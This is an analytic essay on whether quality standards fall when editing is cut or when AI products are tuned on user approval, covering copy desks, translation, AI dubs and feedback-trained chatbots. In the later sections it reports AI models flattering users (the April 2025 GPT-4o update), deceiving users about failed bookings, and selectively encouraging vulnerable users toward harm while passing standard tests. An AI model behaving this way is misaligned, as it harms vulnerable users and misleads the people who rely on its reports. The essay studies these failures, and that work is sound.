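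Nobody seems to have counted the paper's errors before and after it eliminated its copy desk. An anonymous lawyer posted more than 20,000 tweets in 11 months from an account devoted to the paper's typos, but no such account existed when the paper had a copy desk, and the paper was publishing hundreds of articles a day.

The lawyer estimated that the paper quickly fixed 60% to 70% of the mistakes he flagged. Bailey fixed every one that reached him, including misshapen apostrophes that he thought 99% of readers would never see. So his standard had not fallen, but the paper had stopped paying enough people to look for mistakes.

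The closure may do more damage over time, as people who worked under the old system leave. Bailey expected that eventually nobody's job would require knowing the stylebook. Merrill Perlman, a former director of copy at the paper, points out in Vento's *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms* that everyone who now handles a story has a stake in it, while the copy editor had none. The copy desk gave reporters and their editors an outside reference. Journalists who have never worked with one may accept copy that their predecessors would have sent back, even if no individual has become less strict. In 2019, the paper partly restored an outside check by creating a desk for style and standards.

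### Whether readers noticed

If the new system worked, "readers will never notice", the paper's public editor had written in The New York Times' *A Hard Look at Times Editing in the Digital Era*. Fred Vultee, a journalism professor at Wayne State University and a former newspaper editor, had already tested whether readers notice editing. He took eight articles that news sites had apparently posted with little checking, and edited them himself. Then 119 students each read four articles in the edited version and four as originally published. The American Press Institute reports their average ratings:

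| | Unedited | Edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 10.2 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| Organization | 12.4 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Writing | 11.6 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Value | 7.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |

No student saw both versions of the same article, so they noticed the difference without comparing the two directly. Vultee collected the ratings in 2011, after newspapers had already shed more than a quarter of their copy editors. The students' median age was 21, and most got their news mainly from the internet. If exposure to hastily posted stories had destroyed their standards, the two sets of articles should have scored about the same. Their standards could still have fallen somewhat, since nobody ran the same test in 2005 to provide a comparison.

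There are hints that media exposure affects how readers judge editing. Students who watched a lot of television were more lenient toward the unedited stories than light viewers were. Those who got most of their news from the internet thought edited stories less valuable than other students did, according to The Journalist's Resource. But people who care little about prose may prefer television. The value questions also covered whether a story was worth paying for or available free anywhere, and internet readers had good reason to say it was free.

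The experiment has other weaknesses. The questionnaire asked directly about grammar and mistakes, which probably made students look for them. The copy editors' society had started the project to show what editing was worth. Vultee also told Poynter (2012) that some of the "unedited" stories might have had some editing, which would make the measured difference too small.

Readers may also notice an improvement without being willing to pay for it. Even the edited stories scored under 9 for value on a scale that ran to 24, and men rated the edited and unedited versions about equally for value.

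Readers mind some faults more than others. Vultee told Vento that they care little about fine points of style but are bothered by poor organization and unanswered questions. In *If you make a mistake, fix it*, Gramacho reports a Brazilian experiment in which grammatical errors generally did not make health news less credible. But when people thought the text came from the news site G1, they found a corrected version more credible than one with serious errors. People apparently hold a news site to a higher standard than a WhatsApp message. A newspaper may therefore be able to stop enforcing hyphens without dropping anything its readers wanted, but if it stops checking whether stories make sense, it gives them less than they expect.

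### Counting corrections

Printed corrections seem to measure quality independently of readers' approval. Justin Martin and Ralph Martins compared corrections at five newspapers in the year before and the year after copy editing moved out of the newsroom. The Toronto Star had hired an outside company, and the other four had moved the work to their parent companies. The American Press Institute reports that corrections fell at the Newport News Daily Press, rose at the Raleigh News & Observer and did not change at the other three. Across the five papers, corrections of numbers fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

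Five newspapers are too few to explain why the results differed, and other changes during those two years could have affected the results. Outsourced editing is also still done, but elsewhere, so the study provides little evidence about newspapers that cut editing.

A correction appears only if someone notices the mistake, reports it and persuades an editor. If a newspaper makes 1,000 errors a year and readers get 10% of them corrected, it prints 100 corrections. If it later makes 1,500 errors a year and readers get only 6% of them corrected, it prints 90. Someone counting corrections would wrongly conclude that the newspaper had become more accurate.

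In St. Louis, corrections dropped from more than 800 a year in the early 2000s to 546 in 2008, although the copy desk had lost about half its staff. Editors attributed the drop partly to a smaller newspaper and partly to new rules for verifying facts. Reporters there told Stepp that readers were pointing out more errors than before, most of them small, which suggests that corrections did not fall because readers had stopped caring.

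Washington Post readers also complained after the paper went from about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008. In response to what WNYC Studios calls an "outpouring of reader mail", the paper's ombudsman reported an increase in errors. The paper had to bring back some copy editors on contract and give part-timers more shifts, according to CJR's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009). Russial recalls in Poynter (2017) that some regional papers broke up their copy desks in the 1990s and soon began rebuilding them because too many mistakes were getting into print.

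### Why clean copy gets no credit

Abraham Hyatt, who ran the technology site ReadWrite, hired two copy editors and later fired them. He wrote that they slowed publishing almost to a halt, and traffic fell by half in a month. Hyatt summed up the audience's reaction as "No. One. Cared." (quoted in Beaujon, 2014). In about eight months, no reader had commented on the clean copy.

One site's bad month can't establish that copy editing drives readers away, but it is plausible that readers said nothing about the editing, since they can complain about mistakes they see but can't thank anyone for removing ones they never saw. Vultee's students could tell edited stories from unedited ones when he asked them, but a website's traffic figures don't measure whether readers notice the difference.

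The benefits of cutting copy editing also appear sooner than the harm. Suppose a site drops copy editing and gains 2% in traffic from posting faster, but its errors drive away 0.3% of its readers each month. After one month traffic is up by 1.7%, and the manager concludes that the change worked. After seven months the gain is gone, and after two years traffic is down by about 5%. By then the site has changed in many other ways, so probably nobody would connect the decline to the lack of copy editing.

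Lost revenue explains the cuts better than readers' tolerance does. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 45% between 2006 and 2012, according to The Journalist's Resource, and publishers cut reporters nearly as fast as copy editors. Readers probably hadn't stopped wanting news. The top editors in St. Louis said they deliberately cut editing more deeply to protect reporting jobs. The New York Times is harder to explain this way because its digital business was growing. Its executive editor, Dean Baquet, told readers that the aim was to work faster and hire more reporters, not to save money, but he wrote in a memo to staff that the paper needed savings.

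Readers' silence may still explain why cuts to editing last. The Washington Post restored some editing after readers complained. The New York Times gained subscribers after closing its copy desk, which The Ringer takes as a sign that most of them don't worry much about typos. That is probably true, but they also subscribe for the reporting, and a reader who wants the same newspaper without the typos can't buy it anywhere.

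### Translation sold by purpose

Translation agencies have made the lower standard part of the contract. Many now sell "fit for purpose" translation, where the quality depends on what the text is for and how long it will be needed. A hotel review might get raw machine translation, a help article light post-editing, and a legal contract a full human translation. The international standard ISO 18587 (2017) describes the goal of light post-editing as a merely comprehensible text, with no attempt to match human translation.

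Patent professionals also match the translation to the task, but they are choosing for their own use. A company that orders light post-editing is usually buying it for other people to read. In Castilho and O'Brien's experiment, people working from lightly edited instructions completed about four of six tasks. A company might accept that result for its customers even if it wouldn't for its own staff.

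Pay can also lower the quality that a translator delivers. Suppose an agency pays ten cents a word for translation and three cents for light post-editing. To earn $30 an hour, a translator has to get through 300 words an hour when translating and 1,000 when post-editing. At the faster pace, she notices a clumsy sentence but leaves it, because nobody is paying her to fix it. Her own standard doesn't change at first, but it might after some years at that speed, and a younger colleague who has only done post-editing may never have learned to work more slowly.

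### AI subtitles and dubs

Anime viewers have recently rejected AI translations from streaming companies. In July 2025, German subtitles for a new series on Crunchyroll contained the words "ChatGPT said", as GamesRadar+ reports. One subscriber asked how the company could expect people to pay for a service that didn't care about quality. Crunchyroll told Aftermath that an outside supplier had broken its agreement by using AI, and the words disappeared within about a day. Earlier that year, the company's president had told fans it would not use AI for creative work, according to MultiLingual's *Crunchyroll Faces Backlash Over AI-Generated Subtitles Gone Wrong*.

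The English subtitles also contained several translation errors, but the stray label in the German ones exposed the supplier. Without the label, viewers who know no Japanese might have accepted the same subtitles with a few complaints, and the company could have counted every completed episode as approval.

A few months later, Amazon added AI-generated English voices to several series. Viewers and voice actors mocked the flat performances, and Amazon withdrew the English versions of *Banana Fish* and other titles. The flaws were easy to hear, and fans knew what professional dubbing sounded like. According to Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule*, these shows had previously offered only English subtitles. Viewers could therefore have ignored the dub, but they still objected. Some of the anger was about replacing actors, however, and would probably have remained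 even if the voices had been good.

According to Futurism's *Slipped On a Banana Fish*, Amazon left the AI-generated Spanish dubs of Banana Fish and Vinland Saga in place, at least at first. Spanish-speaking viewers may have minded less, or Amazon may have paid less attention to them. A GamesRadar+ headline later described Amazon as "seemingly doubling down" on AI dubs. Viewers in a small market can have high standards and still get poor subtitles. Polish anime fans have complained about bizarre translation errors on paid platforms, and Rzeczpospolita's *Serwisy streamingowe nie szanują polskiego widza. Kuriozalne błędy i niespełnione obietnice* (2026) presents their trouble as an example of how little power Polish customers have over streaming services.

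News organizations have also reversed course, and a single serious error can prompt this when years of small ones do not. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) mentions an international broadcaster that had to end an AI translation service after a politically explosive mistake.

Elsewhere, AI dubbing is spreading with less resistance. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it now reaches 6 million viewers a day on services such as YouTube that add it to ordinary videos as an alternative soundtrack. Few uploaders would have paid for actors, so a rough dub of a cooking video usually replaces no dub at all, and a viewer who accepts it gives nothing up.

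### AI as the copy editor

Newsrooms and writers can also use language models for checking. A copy editor is supposed to fix mistakes and leave the author's meaning alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's revision. The researchers gave the essays and comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

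The models replaced far more words than the students did and pushed the essays toward the same formal, impersonal style. They did this even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. After a grammar edit, the passage was grammatical but contradicted itself. It said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

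The study's main measure is the overall similarity of two texts, so some of the apparent changes in meaning may be changes in style. The models were also small and cheap, and stronger models may follow instructions better. But the example is worrying for anyone who relies on readers to catch mistakes, because smooth prose can hide an error, as it does in a fluent mistranslation.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. About half of those 55 had it write a large part of the text. Compared with people who wrote alone, these heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among them.

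These writers saw what was wrong with their essays and approved of them anyway. That is closer to a lowered standard than anything in the newspaper cases, but their standards may not have dropped. An essay for a paid experiment doesn't need to be original, and someone who writes to a friend in her own voice may not care about using it in an experiment. The heavy users also chose to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about creativity from the start.

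Some professionals also use AI to judge work. A detection program classified 21% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference forbade this. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of the same set of about 9,000 papers. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews 4.13. The paper's abstract gives the difference as "a full point higher", but the paper's own figures show a difference of 0.3. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper for being unclear, while AI reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results.

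If AI writes 21% of the reviews, its higher scores raise the overall average by only about 0.06 points. The change in criteria matters more, because an author who writes unclearly is now more likely to get a reviewer who doesn't object, even if human reviewers are as strict about clarity as before.

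## AI products tuned on users' approval

When a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-up on a bland draft, OpenAI can use the click to train the model that everyone else gets, so the effect can extend beyond that user's own essay. Several companies have described what happened when they tuned products on signals like this. In the best-known case, the company withdrew the resulting version within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

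OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times while it was ChatGPT's default model, from May 2024 to August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

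Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off in tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal problems introduced by the training, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. It was therefore checking the update partly against the same kind of signal that had helped to shape it. The expert testers provided an independent check and noticed the problem, but OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight.

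By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Users were posting screenshots of the model's absurd praise, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called the model's personality annoying. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The people who objected had clearly not lowered their standards. They had used a less flattering version the week before and could compare the two. Screenshots of other people's chats probably helped too, because flattery is easier to recognize when a stranger receives it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called a flattering chatbot objective when it was talking about them.

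But we can't tell from the outcry how many users minded. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand complained, that would be 500,000 people, enough to cause an outcry even if nearly everyone else was content or hadn't noticed. The trial users' approval and the public's complaints could both be genuine. A few days is also far too short to find out whether people would have got used to the flattery.

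In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Delayed ratings would help with appeal that wears off, as the warm chatbot's did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and would catch advice that sounds good at first but turns out badly days later. But they don't provide an independent standard, because they still come from users whose expectations the system has been shaping. If a user's standard has fallen in the meantime, a later rating will reflect the fall more fully than an early one.

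OpenAI goes further in its longer account and promises to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user trial looks good. That would give expert review real weight. The experts' standards could still drift, since people who test chatbots all day may get used to how chatbots write. A panel that included some people who mostly read human writing would be more independent.

### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

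People mocked one version of GPT-4o for flattery, but when OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 months later, in August 2025, others protested so strongly under the hashtag #Keep4o that the company restored it within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many of the rest were too short or vague to classify. Lai also found that posts describing the change as a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." That user wanted something other than intelligence from a chatbot, so the comment doesn't show that they were accepting less of what they wanted.

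The posts came from only 381 accounts. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that people also argued about whether the newer models were adequate replacements. Both studies found posts through the hashtag, so they selected people who already wanted GPT-4o back.

Users' defense of GPT-4o does not show that a flattering model made them want flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so they were defending a different version, and nobody had measured what they wanted before they used GPT-4o. Some may have acquired a taste for its warmth, while others may have stayed with ChatGPT because they already liked warmth.

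In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each, and had an automated judge score every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

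The result doesn't prove that the protesters imagined the change, because GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that many of them were complaining about. Scores so close to the top of the scale also leave little room for differences, and a clinical rubric may not measure what users mean by warmth. The crisis scores are more informative. In a conversation with a child who was harming herself, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Users who loved GPT-4o probably never saw this fault, so their loyalty doesn't show that they would have accepted it.

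When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal because, after its restoration, GPT-4o was an optional older model available mainly to paying customers. If one user in twenty could select it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some fans went to the trouble of making their own substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

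The protests also changed the models that other users got. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The controls are sensible because they let some people have a warm assistant without making everyone else's warmer.

Researchers would find it hard to settle the matter now because, as Wu notes, OpenAI never released a fixed, dated copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024. With a later one, researchers could have shown people the same model years apart and seen whether their opinion of it had changed.

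### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the flattery, because it released several changes together. Meta varied the weight on users' approval and kept the rest of the training the same.

Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a reply they love. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then tuned three versions of a language model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, as judged by reward models trained on experts' choices, and two were also rewarded for predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, hearts rose as intended:

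| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so training made the model more likely to say goodbye. The version tuned most heavily on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

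However, goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, two extra goodbyes per hundred replies would raise hearts by about 2%, but the actual increase was 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed throughout. The extra goodbyes were conspicuous but only a small part of what the training had changed, and removing them would not restore most of the lost helpfulness.

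Before this experiment, Meta had tested the reward model on ten earlier models, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. But Meta had not tuned any of those ten on hearts, so the test could not show what would happen once it did. The researchers had also generally found a positive relation between hearts and helpfulness. After the tuning, the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well, but that relation changed.

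Meta could see this proxy gap because it had kept a separate helpfulness score based on experts' judgements. That score is an imperfect outside reference, since it too comes from a model predicting what people would say. Under the method Han and colleagues used, enough hearts could make up for an unhelpful answer. They suggest instead rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness.

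The test compared groups of users who had different versions but did not track anyone's judgements over time, so it can't show whether people who used the cheerful version for months would have become more or less bothered by its goodbyes.

### Users who are easily influenced

Average approval can also rise because a system treats a few people badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in to the temptation.

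The models learned to use information about each person's character to distinguish the two kinds of user. They encouraged the 2% to act on their temptations and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between these models and the original.

Suppose 98% of users want sound advice, a vulnerable 2% want encouragement instead, and each user approves only of what they want. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval. A model that learns to encourage the vulnerable users, and still gives everyone else sound advice, gets 100%. The second model looks slightly better in the company's figures, although no user's standard has changed.

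Expert review would often miss this. If 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98^50). If she tests the model by chatting with it, she may never see the behaviour, because she doesn't sound like someone it has learned to encourage. Reviewers need to look specifically at conversations with the people most likely to come to harm.

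Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In one setting where it did not, an assistant had to book tickets with a tool that kept failing. When trained on approval alone, the assistant told users that the booking had gone through. With the filter in place, it stopped lying but began to talk people out of the trip so that it wouldn't have to report a failure. The filter provided a standard separate from user approval, but it failed to screen out this behavior.

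Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that a tiny group of such users can be enough to teach a model to give harmful replies, even if the company training it doesn't intend this.

### Learning from complaints

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1% to 3%, and these users tend to have extreme opinions. Collecting more feedback from the same sort of people doesn't correct the imbalance. In the partisan-feedback experiments by Törnberg and colleagues, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of differing answers from 21% to 33%.

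People who never click still complain in the conversation, by writing that the answer is wrong or asking again with more detail. In the 88,920 conversations that Wang and colleagues used, an automated method found dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Their training method, DRIFT, takes a reply that a user complained about and has the current model write a new one using the complaint. It then trains the model to prefer the new reply to the old one, and repeats the process with the improved model.

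A small model scored 48.7 on a test of difficult requests from real users. Two rounds of DRIFT on about 4,000 examples raised its score to 51.1, while a rival method that trained it to imitate replies users had liked lowered its score from 48.7 to 37.9. A larger model showed the same pattern.

The comparison reflects more than the difference between complaints and praise. The liked replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and some may have been worse than what the newer model could already write, so imitating them would have held it back. Even so, the comparison illustrates that a reply that satisfied a user in the past may be a poor target for a better system.

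Complaints are more useful than clicks because users usually explain what was wrong. But users only complain about failures they can see. They don't report a fluent mistranslation, or a fault they have stopped bothering to mention. If users' standards fell, DRIFT would have fewer complaints to learn from, and the company might mistake the drop for progress. Like praise, complaints depend on users' own standards, so they can't serve as an outside reference for those standards.

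### Accepted code

Programming assistants collect a particularly clear acceptance signal. As a programmer types, the assistant suggests the next few lines, and she either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing.

Cursor, a code editor, trains its suggestion model directly on these decisions. Its developers gave an example of how this works in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected score for making a suggestion is

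0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by keeping quiet unless it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) suggests that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Programmers got fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement, but the higher acceptance rate says nothing about whether the code they accepted was better or whether they had become less strict.

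GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, warned in October 2025 that acceptance rates alone can favour short, simple suggestions. The company also measures how much accepted code programmers keep. This delayed rating has the same strength and weakness as OpenAI's. It can detect code that someone deletes ten minutes later, but not a security hole that nobody has found.

Independent evidence on quality is hard to separate from evidence on speed. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they read every line, so their standards do not seem to have been low. But they took 19% longer with the tools while believing they had been about 20% faster, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to how much the tools had helped. The tools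 have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging how much the tools help them.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. It reports that the projects using Cursor produced code much faster at first, but that this advantage soon faded. Their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checkers, and these changes lasted. Quality therefore declined by measures that don't depend on users' approval. The programmers may have come to tolerate messier code, or they may simply have had more code than they had time to read.

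A January 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, favours the second explanation. Nearly all the programmers surveyed said they did not fully trust AI-written code, yet only about half said they always checked it before adding it to a project. People whose standards had fallen would presumably trust the code more. These programmers resemble the New York Times's remaining editors, who still cared about mistakes but had less time to look for them. But none of this research tested the same programmers on the same code before and after a year of using an assistant, so lower standards remain possible.

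Programming has an advantage over conversation because tests can check whether code works without relying on anyone's opinion. But they provide an independent standard only if someone other than the assistant decides what they should test.

### When five stars stop meaning much

A company that tracks approval over years must also consider whether people keep using the scale in the same way. Online marketplaces have a longer record of ratings than AI products do. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), the economists Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a large online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. Average ratings rose over the years until most freelancers had nearly perfect scores.

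Public ratings might have risen because freelancers got better or because the bad ones left. To test whether employers had instead become more generous, the economists compared the public ratings with the same employers' private feedback and written reviews. The marketplace had begun asking employers for private feedback that the freelancer would not see, and these scores did not rise along with the public ones. Written reviews that expressed the same degree of satisfaction came with more stars in later years than in earlier ones.

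The economists argue that employers avoid giving bad ratings because they don't like to hurt freelancers. As average ratings rise, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers who would once have given four stars give five, which raises the average again. When the marketplace started showing future employers a summary of the private scores, those scores began to rise too.

Suppose employers' private opinions of freelancers' work are spread evenly from 1 to 10. If employers give five stars for an 8 or higher, 30% of freelancers get five stars. If they later give five stars for a 6 or higher, 50% do, even though the work and the employers' opinions of it haven't changed. A drop in the opinion needed for a given number of stars isn't standard drift, since an employer who publicly awards five stars may privately have decided never to hire that person again.

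Users feel less of this pressure when they rate chatbots, because no one loses a job over a thumbs-down. Those who have grown fond of a chatbot may still feel bad about criticizing it. Comparing their ratings with a second record that isn't under the same pressure would show whether their use of the scale had shifted.

AI companies could build such a record cheaply by mixing the same few hundred saved answers, with faults of known severity, into the new answers that people rate each year. If ratings of the saved answers rise, the raters or their use of the scale have changed, and the company can correct for it. Saved answers written by people or by a competitor's model would both reveal such a change and show what a good answer looks like, while answers from the company's own earlier model would only reveal the change.

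### Written standards

A company can also write down how its product should behave and judge the product against that document instead of users' approval. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* already discouraged flattery, but it did not prevent the April 2025 update. OpenAI had no launch test to check whether the model complied. Six months later, the *Model Spec* (2025) still acknowledged that OpenAI's production models did not fully reflect it.

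OpenAI has since built such a test. On its alignment blog, it reports 72% compliance with the Spec for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The company notes that some increase was to be expected because the Spec has changed since it trained the older models. Still, GPT-4o, the model people campaigned to keep, scored lowest, which is further reason not to treat users' devotion as a measure of quality.

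The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the Spec, the model should also consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to consequences she has overlooked. That informed response is closer to her standard than to her acceptance signal. But the model must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

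The Spec is a standard independent of users' approval. Neither the model nor its users' clicks produce it, and it stays the same between editions however much people enjoy being flattered. It is less independent of OpenAI, which writes the Spec, trains the models and grades the results. A company under commercial pressure could lower the written standard to match what its customers reward, just as the bank's managers could plan staffing around a shrinking estimate of how long a loan order should take.

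OpenAI publishes dated editions, so outsiders can at least check for this. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 edition with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He thought most of the line edits were improvements but regretted that OpenAI had played down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which it had classed as guidance on style.
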